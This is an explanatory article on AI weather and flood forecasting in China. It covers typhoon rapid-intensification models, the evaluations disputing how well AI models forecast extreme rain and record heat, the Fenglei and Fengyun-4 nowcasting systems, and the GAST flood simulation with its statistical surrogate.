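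Han Bowei, an engineer at the center, said that all the conclusions rest on satellite observations and that forecasters can verify them. The system displays the images and data behind each statement, which is a sensible precaution against invented text. A forecaster can check whether the report has the eye in the right place, but no current image can confirm a statement about how the storm will develop. Han gave no error figures for those statements. The 27-second report saves some reading time on a busy night with several storms, but it can't be better than the estimates that go into it.

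### The rapid-intensification model

Rapid intensification is most dangerous just before landfall, when there is no time left to evacuate more people. Rammasun in 2014, Hato in 2017 and Yagi in 2024 all intensified rapidly before landfall (CGTN, 2026). In 2026 the National Meteorological Center and the Hong Kong Observatory began using a model that forecasts rapid intensification 24 hours ahead. Li Qinglan's team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology built it, along with a 12-hour version. Li told Feng (2026) that the model had been running for about three weeks by mid-June and had followed Typhoon Jangmi in real time.

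The model combines four methods based on decision trees instead of simulating the atmosphere. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the clouds around the eye form an even ring. Li told Du that a more symmetrical core makes rapid intensification more likely. The first method is a single decision tree. The second, a random forest, combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a different sample of cases. The other two, AdaBoost and LightGBM, build trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These methods suit a problem with few examples because they need much less data than a large neural network.

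Li's team tested the model on all cases of 24-hour rapid intensification in the North Atlantic from 2016 to 2020. According to Li, it detected more cases than the US National Hurricane Center's best system and gave fewer false alarms. That is a demanding comparison. The North Atlantic also has unusually good data because American aircraft regularly fly into hurricanes there and measure the wind, whereas routine flights into western Pacific typhoons ended in 1987.

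The physics of rapid intensification is the same in both oceans, and the FourCastNet experiment suggests that a model can carry over some of what it learns about strong storms. But the quality of the observations could make a large difference. Suppose that two satellite estimates, 24 hours apart, each have a typical error of 5.4 metres per second. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the change between them is

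5.4 × √2 = 7.6 metres per second

which is half of the 15 metres per second that defines rapid intensification. In the Pacific, some of the model's apparent misses and false alarms would really be errors in the record, and its inputs would be less accurate too.

The frequency of rapid intensification also affects how much a forecaster should trust a warning. A model might detect 60% of cases and give a false alarm in 5% of the other forecasts. If 50 out of 1,000 forecasts precede rapid intensification, the model gives 30 correct warnings and about 48 false ones, so 38% of its warnings are right. If 100 do, it gives 60 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so 57% are right. The same model's warnings can therefore be more reliable in one ocean than in another, and only a test in the Pacific can show how reliable they are there.

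Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure for that test. The Typhoon Committee's report gives an accuracy of more than 75% for an earlier CMA model, which uses satellite images to predict rapid intensification within 12 hours. But if only one period in ten led to rapid intensification, a forecaster who never predicted it would be 90% accurate.

Human forecasters still help to predict rapid intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts detected it more often than its computer models did in the eastern Pacific in 2025. Dolphin would be a good first test of the Chinese model. According to NASA's *Super Typhoon Dolphin in the Northwest Pacific Ocean* (2026), it grew from a tropical storm into a super typhoon in two days, over water of 29 to 30 °C and with little change of wind with height to disrupt it. Those conditions favour rapid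 intensification, so a useful model should have given a warning. Storms that had similar conditions but did not strengthen would be a harder test.

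## Forecasting extreme rain, from days ahead to the next few hours

A typhoon's inner core is too small for a global AI model to represent well, and the storms that cause flash floods are even smaller. A thunderstorm may drop most of its rain on an area a few kilometres across.

### Why global models miss the heaviest rain

On a grid with points 25 km apart, each point represents 625 square kilometres. Suppose that 150 mm of rain falls on 25 of those square kilometres and 5 mm on the rest. The average is

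(25 × 150 + 600 × 5) / 625 = 10.8 mm

A perfect forecast for that point would therefore be about 11 mm, typical of an ordinary wet day, even though people under the storm would be flooded.

Heavy rain is also rare in a network's training data. China's weather service calls 50 mm in a day a rainstorm. In eastern China, that amount lies roughly between the 95th and 99th percentiles of daily rainfall, and in the arid west it is above the 99.9th, according to Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Forecasting Capability of Multi-Model Blending Algorithms for Extreme Precipitation*. They add that reanalyses smooth rainfall, so peak amounts in them are often lower than rain gauges record. A network that matched its training data perfectly would still predict too little rain in the worst storms.

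The usual scores favour smooth forecasts of rain as well as wind. The table compares three forecasts of a hypothetical storm that drops 200 mm of rain on one of ten valleys and 10 mm on each of the others.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Highest amount forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm in the valley next door, 10 mm elsewhere | 85 mm | 200 mm |
| 10 mm in every valley | 60 mm | 10 mm |
| 29 mm in every valley | 57 mm | 29 mm |

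The last forecast has the smallest error and the right regional total, but only the first, which has the largest error, would put officials on alert. Loveday and Hertneky suggested a fairer method in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025). They treat the forecasts for neighbouring grid points as an ensemble, so a forecast that puts the storm in the next valley counts as a partial success.

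### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The rarest weather is the hardest test for a model that learns from the past. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared how ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, Pangu, FuXi and Google's GraphCast forecast record-breaking weather. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records.

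The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. Only about one temperature value in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model could forecast all of them badly and still have an excellent average score.

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than the physics model, except for Pangu's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking weather, the physics model was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near each place's past extreme.

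The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so if Pangu and FuXi both predict that a heatwave will stay below the record, their agreement is only limited evidence that it will.

Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases and depends heavily on resolution. Their study gives reason to worry about forecasts of extreme rain, but it doesn't measure how good any model's are.

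Later papers dispute how much the study proves, even about temperature. Suppose that a certain kind of day is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts 39 °C, the correct average. If it is checked only on the days that broke the record, its forecast is 3 °C too low every time. Such a test rewards whoever predicts extremes most often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

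Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem, so they ran another test on cases where both GraphCast and the physics model had forecast a record. The physics model still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can fall further short as the margin grows. The growing error alone therefore doesn't show that AI models have a ceiling.

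Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the temperature result depends on the reference data. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues had checked the AI models against ERA5 and the physics model against ECMWF's own analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every two-day forecast against ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors on record heat and cold than the physics model. When they used ECMWF's analysis for every model, the physics model was best. The physics model predicted the strength of record winds better with either reference, so that part of the original finding is firmer.

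Ensembles avoid much of the dispute because they can give a record a probability even when their average forecast stays below it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on the record heat of 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the two AI ensembles.

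A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so much of that gap came from a consistent bias that weather services already know how to remove. But both AI ensembles still did better than the corrected forecasts on a score that also penalizes false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that all four beat ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting record heat and cold, though results for wind were mixed. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement in forecasting record heat two days ahead came from occasions when no record was set. It raised fewer false alarms, which is useful, but was hardly better when a record was set.

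These papers make a good case that AI ensembles can forecast unprecedented heat. But single forecasts from Pangu and FuXi still understate extremes, and neither paper tested a Chinese ensemble or rainfall forecasts.

### Tests on rain

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, a reply to Zhang and colleagues, found that GraphCast forecast record 24-hour rainfall in 2020 better than ECMWF's physics model at every lead time tested, from one day to ten. The advantage was largest at short lead times.

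The comparison measures how much information a forecast contains, rather than whether it predicts the right amount of rain. If a model's forecasts of 30 mm usually preceded 70 mm of rain, the method treats 30 mm as a sign of 70 mm and doesn't penalize the difference. A weather service could make the same correction, but it would have to work it out from earlier years, while this study used the forecasts it was scoring. The grid points were also about 170 km apart at the equator, which is too coarse to test forecasts for individual valleys. The result therefore suggests only that GraphCast may be better at showing which province will have exceptional rain.

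AI did much worse in a Tsinghua University test of local rainfall peaks. In *Evaluating AI Weather Models for Crisis Detection*, Huang (2026) tested GraphCast, FuXi, ECMWF's AIFS and the American physics model GFS on four extreme rain events from 2024, none of them in China. Huang divided the highest six-hour rainfall in each forecast by the highest in a satellite-based record corrected with rain gauges, so a ratio of 1 means the forecast peak was as high as the recorded one. The table gives the ratios for forecasts three days ahead.

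| Event | GFS | Best AI model | Worst AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Oman | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Tanzania | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Nepal | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| England and Wales | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

When 240 mm of rain fell on Kathmandu, Nepal, in a day, even the best AI model predicted less than a third of the peak. The AI models did far better in England and Wales, where winter storms brought widespread rain of 50 to 100 mm. If this pattern holds in China, the models should be more useful for the long, steady rains of the south than for the sudden downpours of the north.

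The ratio somewhat overstates GFS's skill because it ignores location. In the ten-valley example, the forecast with 200 mm in the wrong valley would get a perfect 1. The AI models also started from GFS's initial states, which may have put GraphCast and FuXi at a disadvantage because they were trained on ERA5. Four events chosen for their severity can't show how often the models fail, and the satellite record is less reliable in mountains. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain the loss of two-thirds or more of the peak in three of the four events. Huang advises against using AI models alone to trigger local evacuations or to give an all-clear.

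*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for the storm in the Emirates. They found that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions, which the title calls translocation. Both findings could be right, since a model can correctly forecast days ahead where it will be unusually wet and still underestimate the heaviest rain there.

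Rain also appears to be harder for AI models to predict than other weather. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) tested three models and found the lowest skill for total rainfall, followed by wind. Results differed greatly between models, and one that uses a separate network to predict rain did especially badly on the August 2022 floods in Pakistan.

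### How well China's forecasts catch heavy rain

In a CMA trial of AI models in 2025, Huawei's Pangu rose from seventh place in January to second in May. It got better at predicting the strength and extent of several heavy rains across southern China in April, according to The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025). The original Pangu doesn't predict rain, so Huawei must have entered an extended version or a system built around it. The newspaper gave no rain scores.

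Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at CMA's National Meteorological Center, checked forecasts of 24-hour rain against gauges at 2,411 Chinese weather stations from April to September 2025. Their AI system blends the rain forecasts of six physics models, including ECMWF's and three of CMA's own, and is not itself a global weather model.

They reported two scores for each forecast. One is the threat score, T. The other is the bias score, b, which is the number of times a model forecast heavy rain divided by the number of times it occurred. Together they give the share of heavy rains that the model caught:

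share caught = T × (1 + b) / (1 + T)

For rainfall of 100 mm or more in a day, ECMWF's model had a threat score of 0.042 and a bias score of 0.123. It therefore correctly forecast about 5% of such cases (0.042 × 1.123 / 1.042). The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for other forecasts.

| Forecast | Threat score, 50 mm | Threat score, 100 mm | Forecasts of 100 mm per 100 cases | Cases caught |
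|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 0.152 | 0.042 | 12 | 5 |
| CMA's Guangdong physics model | 0.177 | 0.059 | 116 | 12 |
| CMA's Shanghai physics model | 0.148 | 0.049 | 216 | 15 |
| CMA's existing blend | 0.223 | 0.107 | 122 | 21 |
| New AI blend | 0.245 | 0.101 | 87 | 17 |

ECMWF's model rarely forecast 100 mm of rain. The Shanghai model caught three times as many cases, but only by forecasting such rain more than twice as often as it fell. The AI blend was clearly the best at 50 mm. At 100 mm, its threat score was more than double that of ECMWF's model but slightly below that of the blend CMA already uses. Even the existing blend failed to forecast almost four out of five of these extreme rains at the exact stations where they fell.

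### Attempts to restore the peaks

The AI blend reduces smoothing by predicting categories before amounts. A network first estimates the probability of six classes of rain at each point, from dry to more than 100 mm. In training, its loss for each class is essentially

1 − 2 × sum of (*p* × *g*) / (sum of *p* + sum of *g*)

where *p* is the forecast probability at a point, and *g* is 1 if rain of that class fell there and 0 if it didn't. This rewards overlap between the forecast and real rain areas, much as the threat score does, and dry points with a forecast of zero don't count. Rare classes get more weight, an approach that Fengqing's developers also took when they weighted its training toward dangerous weather.

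The system then multiplies each probability by a typical rainfall amount for the class and adds the results. A point with a 30% chance of 37.5 mm, a 60% chance of 75 mm and a 10% chance of 200 mm gets about 76 mm. Where the network predicts the top class, the system instead takes amounts from ECMWF's forecast, giving the highest amount to the point with the highest estimate. The network can improve the location of the heaviest rain, but the peak amount still comes largely from ECMWF's physics model.

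Better training data helped too. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on gridded rainfall alone, it forecast 100 mm of rain only 61% as often as such rain occurred. Adding station gauges raised that to 87% and the threat score from 0.094 to 0.101. Developers can therefore correct some of the weakness in AI rain forecasts by improving the data, without a new kind of network.

*FuXi-Extreme* (2023) instead applies a diffusion model, the type of network behind GenCast, to FuXi's forecasts for the first five days. The model uses FuXi's smooth map as a guide and fills in the missing fine detail of rain and wind.

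Sharp detail can still be in the wrong place. If a diffusion model had no information about the storm's location, it might turn 29 mm in all ten valleys into 200 mm in one of them, and it would pick the right valley one time in ten. Running it many times would produce a forecast of a 10% chance of disaster in each valley, which is more useful than a single sharp map or a smooth one. The developers also judged FuXi-Extreme against ERA5, so a good score means that its peaks resemble ERA5's, which may be lower than the real ones.

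Other researchers use AI to forecast the large-scale weather and physics models to forecast the rain. Wang (2026), in *Improving forecasts of extreme rainfall induced by landfalling typhoon Bebinca (2024)*, used forecasts from FuXi, Pangu and FengWu to drive a regional physics model at the Shanghai Central Meteorological Observatory. Zhang and colleagues suggest training AI models on extreme events from climate simulations, which can supply many plausible storms that no one has yet observed. That might help AI models avoid the failure on unseen cyclones in the FourCastNet experiment, as long as the simulated storms are realistic.

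### How Fenglei forecasts the next three hours

Once a storm has formed, forecasters can see on radar where rain is falling, and their task changes from predicting new storms to following existing ones, for which CMA uses Fenglei. Bi and Dai confirm that Fenglei is the operational version of NowcastNet, which was renamed when it passed CMA's review in July 2024. Baker (2024) reported in *Two AI-powered echo forecasting systems arrive at the China Meteorological Administration* that CMA was using it nationwide by September.

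The older method, optical flow, estimates how rain areas are moving from successive radar images and slides them forward. It works well for a short time, but it can't make a storm grow, weaken or appear. NowcastNet allows for these changes with an equation for the rain rate R:

∂R/∂t + v · ∇R = s

The first term is the change in rain at a fixed place, and the second accounts for rain moving past with velocity v. The right-hand side, s, is the growth or decay of the storm itself. Optical flow in effect sets s to zero. If a storm of 40 mm an hour moves east at 30 km an hour, optical flow predicts 40 mm an hour at a point 60 km further east after two hours. If the storm is also strengthening by 10 mm an hour every hour, the equation predicts 60 mm an hour there.

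One network estimates v and s from recent radar images and uses them in the equation to move and change the larger rain areas, which keeps those areas physically plausible. A second network, guided by the first network's forecast, adds details the size of individual thunderstorms, though these can't be predicted exactly. During training, another network learns to distinguish the resulting images from real radar images, which discourages blurring.

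Yuchen Zhang, Long and colleagues tested NowcastNet on radar data from China and the United States in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (2023). The system forecasts rain up to three hours ahead for areas of 2,048 by 2,048 km. When 62 professional meteorologists from across China compared its forecasts with those of other leading methods, they ranked NowcastNet first in 71% of cases. This is good evidence that forecasters find its maps useful, but people may also prefer a map because it looks realistic.

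In a separate American test, *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* used a threat score to compare NowcastNet with HRRR, a high-resolution American physics model. For rain above 16 mm an hour, NowcastNet's median score was 0.30 and HRRR's was 0.04. A model that scores 0.30 and forecasts such rain exactly as often as it occurs correctly forecasts 46% of cases. NowcastNet's improvement over HRRR is large, but 16 mm an hour is well below the rates that cause the worst flash floods.

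Sheng, Long and colleagues (2025), who developed the operational model Fenglei, tested it on radar data from 2023 in *Verification and Case Evaluation of the "Fenglei" V1 Meteorological Nowcasting Model*. Its threat score for severe storms was 33% higher than that of optical flow, and its advantage was greatest after the first hour. That timing is consistent with the model having learned something about how storms grow and decay, which matters more as time passes.

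Fenglei's first version forecast radar echoes, which a forecaster still had to convert into rain. Radar measures reflectivity, Z, which depends on the sixth power of a raindrop's diameter, while the water in a drop depends on the third power. One 2 mm drop therefore reflects as much as 64 drops of 1 mm but contains only as much water as eight of them. A common formula assumes a typical mixture of drops:

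Z = 200 × R^1.6

With this formula, a 50-decibel echo means about 49 mm of rain an hour and a 45-decibel echo about 24 mm, so an error of just 5 decibels in a strong echo can double or halve the estimated rain. Another formula, often used for thunderstorms, gives 63 mm an hour for a 50-decibel echo, so a flood model would get quite different amounts of water from the same radar forecast depending on which formula was used.

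The December 2025 upgrade made Fenglei predict rain amounts directly, according to CGTN. In principle, a network trained on measured rain can learn when a radar echo means more or less water than usual. Zhang Xiaowen, who leads the Fenglei team, told Zhao Yimeng that the model was markedly better than CMA's existing products at forecasting rain above 50 mm an hour, but she gave no figures. CMA's two examples of success are a sudden storm in Beijing and an extreme rainstorm in Henan. Both date from June 2025, six months before the upgrade was announced, so they may not show what it added.

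### Watching storms from the Fengyun-4 satellite

Radar detects a storm only after raindrops or ice have formed, and it covers little of the sea. A satellite can detect the growing cloud earlier. Its infrared instruments measure the temperature of the cloud top, which falls as the cloud grows taller. If the air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre, a cloud top that cools by 26 °C in half an hour has risen 4 km, a sign of a strong updraft.

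In October 2026 the National Satellite Meteorological Center presented a model that uses two hours of images from the Fengyun-4 satellite to warn of severe storms. It predicts how the clouds will develop and identifies likely thunderstorms. Han Bowei told China Daily that the model can predict the storms' occurrence, development and intensity four hours ahead.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using a deep diffusion model of satellite data*, an early version of a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Like FuXi-Extreme, the method uses a diffusion model, in this case to produce a sequence of plausible cloud images. In tests with data from the Fengyun-4A satellite, the system forecast storms over about 20 million square kilometres, with an image every 15 minutes at a resolution of 4 km.

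The China Meteorological Administration's *Satellite Data powers new breakthroughs in weather forecasting research* puts the model's "effective lead time" for severe storms at four hours. That is an hour longer than Fenglei's range, but the satellite model predicts cloud tops and infers the storms below, whereas Fenglei predicts rain. A tall, cold cloud may drop 20 mm of rain an hour or 80, a difference that determines whether a street floods. The satellite model is therefore better suited to an early alert, which forecasters can refine with radar as the storm develops. The agency presented the model after the main flood season of 2026, so its first full season in service will be 2027 at the earliest.

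### Nanyang's radars during Dolphin

Nanyang, a city in Henan, lies in a basin with mountains on three sides. Typhoon Dolphin brought widespread heavy rain there from 10 August 2026, the day after it made landfall. The city's weather bureau tracked the storms with five radars and a ground-based instrument that measures the air above it, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026).

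Several local radars can detect rain that a distant one misses. A radar beam travels almost straight while the ground curves away beneath it. A beam tilted half a degree upward is about 1.5 km above flat ground 100 km away, and about 4 km above it at 200 km. The beam can pass over the lowest part of a storm, where rain may be strengthening or evaporating, and mountains can block it completely.

Four of Nanyang's radars are new X-band models with a wavelength of about 3 cm. They show fine detail, but heavy rain weakens their signal, so one storm can hide another behind it. The fifth is an S-band radar with a wavelength of about 10 cm, and its signal passes through heavy rain much better. The X-band radars steer their beams electronically, so they scan faster than a radar that has to turn and tilt a dish. A scan every minute or two is far more useful than one every six minutes when a thunderstorm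 can double in strength within ten.

All five radars send out both horizontal and vertical waves. Large raindrops flatten as they fall and reflect the horizontal wave more strongly, while tumbling hailstones reflect the two about equally. Forecasters can use the difference to estimate drop size, which reduces the uncertainty in estimating rainfall from radar echoes. Better radar data can also improve a model like Fenglei, because an error in the first image carries over into all three hours of its forecast.

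The bureau also receives video from underpasses, tunnels, river embankments and mountain villages, so forecasters can compare the radar picture with conditions on the ground. The Global Times article doesn't report how much extra warning time the radars gave during Dolphin, or how many warnings were false.

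## GAST, the flood model called a "super brain"

GAST, a model from Hou Jingming's team at Xi'an University of Technology, computes which streets and underpasses will flood, how deeply and how soon. Cities need this information as well as a rain forecast, which shows how much water will fall on an area. GAST stands for "GPU Accelerated Surface Water Flow and Transport Model" (a GPU is a graphics processor). Sun reported in the Global Times that combining GAST with AI cuts the time a flood simulation takes from hours to minutes or even seconds.

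GAST's core is a simulation that contains no AI. It calculates how water moves across a map of the ground by solving equations of motion, much as a physics model does for the atmosphere. *Application of efficient high-resolution hydrodynamic model to simulations of flood propagation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a full hydrodynamic model that runs on graphics processors, and tested it on a flood in Morpeth, a town in northern England, of a size that occurs about once in 100 years.

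The team has since added machine learning. A statistical model trained on the results of many GAST simulations estimates the flood from a new storm quickly because it doesn't have to run the simulation. The simulation itself is fast because it runs on graphics processors. *Rapid Forecasting Method for Flood Process* (Pan and Hou, 2026) lists the simulation and the AI method as separate innovations, so a speed figure for "GAST" means little unless it is clear which one was used.

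### What goes into the simulation

The simulation divides the ground into square cells, each with a height and a surface type. It calculates the depth, speed and direction of the water in each cell throughout the storm, using rainfall data from a forecast or from gauges. The depths also show which areas flood.

*Simulation and analysis of urban waterlogging process characteristics* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses drone scans to map ground height in Haishu, a district of the coastal city of Ningbo, in 2 m cells. Most of the study area lies less than 4 m above sea level. The paper classes each cell as green space, road, river or building, each with its own rate of absorbing water. Green space absorbs 10 mm an hour and roads 3 mm, so in a downpour of 50 mm an hour most of the rain stays on the surface of both.

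Pan, Hou and colleagues used coarser cells of 10 m for Qinhan, a new urban district near Xi'an, in *Rapid forecasting of urban waterlogging based on K-nearest neighbor and hydrodynamic model* (2023). A cell that size can contain a whole street, so kerbs and low walls disappear from the map. Smaller cells take more computation. Halving their width quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of time steps, because each step must be shorter. Going from 10 m to 2 m would multiply the work by 125.

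### How the water moves

GAST uses the shallow water equations, which treat a flood as a thin sheet. They ignore vertical motion and use the average speed between the surface and the ground. If *h* is the depth, *u* and *v* are the speeds in the two horizontal directions, and *r* is the rate of rain that doesn't soak away, the first equation is

∂h/∂t + ∂(uh)/∂x + ∂(vh)/∂y = r

The depth in a cell therefore changes only when water crosses its edges or falls on it. Suppose 0.5 cubic metres of water a second flow into a 10 m square cell from uphill and 0.3 flow out. Rain of 36 mm an hour adds only 0.001 cubic metres a second. The cell covers 100 square metres, so the depth rises by 0.201 / 100 metres, or about 2 mm, every second. Almost all of that water fell somewhere else, so an error in the terrain map can make the model predict a flood in the wrong street even if the rain forecast is perfect.

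The second equation gives the momentum in the *x* direction, and a matching one covers *y*:

∂(uh)/∂t + ∂(u²h + gh²/2)/∂x + ∂(uvh)/∂y = −gh × ∂z/∂x − C × u × √(u² + v²)

Here *z* is the height of the ground and *g* is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The terms on the left represent the momentum that moving water carries between cells and the push from deeper water in neighbouring cells. On the right, the first term represents gravity pulling water downhill and the second represents friction.

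The friction coefficient is

C = g × n² / h^(1/3)

where *n* measures the roughness of the surface. When friction exactly balances the slope, the water moves at a steady speed of

h^(2/3) × √slope / n

Pan and colleagues set the roughness coefficient *n* at 0.01 for roads and 0.1 for farmland and woods, using values from earlier publications rather than measurements on site. With these values, water 10 cm deep on a 1% slope would run down a road at about 2.2 metres per second, fast enough to knock people over, but through a field at about 0.22 metres per second.

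The slope term causes a subtler problem. Picture a still pond that is 2 m deep in one cell and 1 m deep in the next, because the ground there is 1 m higher. The deeper water pushes towards the shallower with a force, in suitable units, of

9.81 × (2² − 1²) / 2 = 14.7

The slope pushes back with 9.81 times the depth times the 1 m rise. With the average depth of 1.5 m, that is also 14.7, so the pond stays still. If the program used the 2 m depth instead, it would get 19.6, and the simulated pond would start to flow by itself. On a map with millions of uneven cells, such false currents could ruin a forecast. GAST avoids them by converting the slope term into flows across the edges of each cell, where it cancels the pressure exactly.

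*A graphics processing unit-based robust numerical model for solute transport* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team computes those flows in a version of the model that also tracks pollution. The program treats each edge as a dam that has just vanished, with different water levels on its two sides, and uses a standard approximate formula to calculate the resulting flow. This works for both a slow rise in a street and a sudden wave, which many simpler methods smear out or turn into false ripples. Cells at the flood's boundary need special care because a small error there can produce a negative depth.

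### Drains and tides

GAST simulates only surface flow, so the team links it to SWMM, a widely used program that computes flow in storm drains. The Haishu network has 943 stretches of pipe, 960 manholes and 19 outlets.

At each manhole, the computer compares the water level in the street with the level in the pipe. As long as the water in the pipe stays below the ground, street water spills in as it would over a weir. Once the pipe's level is above the ground, the flow through the opening is

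Q = m × A × √(2g × difference in level)

where *A* is the area of the opening and *m* a coefficient between 0 and 1. With an opening of 0.25 square metres, an *m* of 0.6 and a street level 10 cm above the pipe's, 0.21 cubic metres a second go down the drain. If the level in the pipe then rises by 20 cm, the same amount comes back up into the street.

A high tide can cause such a rise by blocking the outlets. Liu and colleagues simulated storms that occur about once in 50 years together with a high tide on Ningbo's Yong River. Peak flow through one tidal outlet was 50% lower when rain and tide peaked together than when the rain peaked first. (Their paper gives the largest flooded area as 119,800 square kilometres, more than the whole of Zhejiang province. They presumably meant square metres.)

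This kind of model needs data on drainage pipes, which don't exist for most urban areas, according to *An Efficient Method for Approximately Simulating Drainage Capability for Urban Flood* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes a way to approximate the drains. Even a complete pipe map only shows the drains as built, so the simulation can miss a flood caused by leaves or rubbish blocking a grating.

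### The computing behind a 30-second flood

Sun reported that GAST completes simulations with more than 3 million computational units, or cells, within 30 seconds. Readers can't judge that speed without knowing how many time steps the run took.

A step must be short enough that a wave can't jump across a cell. Waves in shallow water travel at √(gh) on top of the speed of the water itself, and the team applies a safety factor of 0.5, so the longest step is

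0.5 × cell width / (speed + √(g × depth))

With 5 m cells and water 1 m deep moving at 1 metre per second, each time step is 2.5 / 4.13, or about 0.6 seconds, so one hour of flooding needs about 6,000 steps. With 3 million cells, that makes 18 billion cell updates. GAST does the flow calculation twice in each step for greater accuracy. Deeper or faster water anywhere on the map would shorten the steps.

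Graphics processors suit this work because each update depends only on a cell and its neighbours, so they can update thousands of cells at once. In one of Hou, Shi and colleagues' tests, a graphics processor was 9.8 to 44.6 times as fast as an ordinary processor, depending on the size of the grid. In a smaller test it was only 3.6 times as fast. The team saved results only at the end of each run, because copying them out during the run slows the calculation, so a forecast that updates a map every few minutes would gain somewhat less. *A GPU-based hydrodynamic numerical model for urban rainstorm inundation simulations* (Han, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also reports much faster flood simulations with graphics processors, for part of the Xixian New Area, which includes Qinhan.

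Sun didn't say what period the 30-second run covered. If it covered an hour of flooding on 5 m cells, it performed 600 million cell updates a second. The timings from Qinhan suggest that the run either covered much less than an hour or wasn't a simulation at all. Qinhan's grid has 2,821 by 1,305 cells, or 3.68 million, and simulating a storm of three and a half hours took 1,485 seconds. At the speeds Pan and colleagues recorded for their three test storms, 30 seconds of computing would cover three to five minutes of flooding.

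Their statistical model, by contrast, took 17 seconds on the same grid, which fits the figure of "more than 3 million" cells in under 30 seconds quite well. This isn't proof, because a newer processor, or several working together, could also have sped up the simulation. But if the figure does come from the statistical model, the speed is due to AI, and the word "simulation" is wrong.

The table compares the two methods. The last row comes from a study of a mountain valley in northern Shaanxi, *A rapid forecasting method for mountain flood disaster* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2022).

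| Place and cells | Period simulated | Simulation | Statistical model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qinhan, 3.68 million | 3.5 hours | 1,485 s | 17.0 s | 87 |
| Qinhan, 3.68 million | 5 hours | 1,842 s | 17.2 s | 107 |
| Qinhan, 3.68 million | 7 hours | 3,701 s | 17.0 s | 218 |
| Mountain valley, 232,037 | 10 hours | 1,688 s | 2.2 s | 767 |

*AI-driven rapid simulation and forecasting techniques for flooding processes* (Hou, Pan and Chen, 2024) reports an overall speed gain of 300 to 400 times, with similar accuracy. In Qinhan the ratio depends mainly on the length of the storm, because the statistical model takes 17 seconds whatever the length. That model estimates only the flood at its worst. The simulation follows the water from the start of the rain, so it also shows when the water will arrive, which someone who has to close an underpass needs to know. Because of this difference,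 the ratios overstate how much faster one can get the same answer.

### How the statistical model learns from simulations

For Qinhan, the team simulated 100 storms and stored the resulting floods. Eighty were artificial "design storms", 5 were real storms that had caused serious flooding, and 15 came from the provincial weather service's archive of forecasts. If every run had taken as long as the shortest one in the table, all 100 would have taken about 41 hours of computing. Most of the computing happens before the forecast, as with an AI weather model.

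The method, k-nearest neighbours, is one of the simplest in machine learning. It describes each storm by a few numbers, such as the rain in its wettest hour and in its wettest three hours. When a new storm comes, it finds the most similar ones in the store and averages their floods. Suppose that the forecast is for 30 mm in the wettest hour and 60 mm in the wettest three, and that these are the closest matches:

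| Stored storm | Wettest hour | Wettest three hours | Depth in an underpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 mm | 55 mm | 0.30 m |
| B | 33 mm | 62 mm | 0.42 m |
| C | 25 mm | 60 mm | 0.33 m |

The estimate for the underpass is the average, 0.35 m. The computer does the same for every other cell. It can also give closer matches more weight.

Because the model averages the floods from a storm's nearest neighbours, it can't predict a flood worse than the worst one stored, even for a storm with twice as much rain as any in the store. The simulation doesn't have this limit, since its equations apply to any amount of water. The FourCastNet experiment found a similar weakness in an AI weather model trained without strong cyclones, but the problem is easier to fix here because the team can invent heavier storms and simulate them.

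The design storms used to train the model lasted three hours, and the largest was of a size expected once in 50 years. By the paper's rainfall formula, that storm would drop about 81 mm of rain, including 65 mm in the wettest hour. Unless one of the other 20 storms was larger, a cloudburst of 100 mm in an hour would be heavier than anything in the model's training data.

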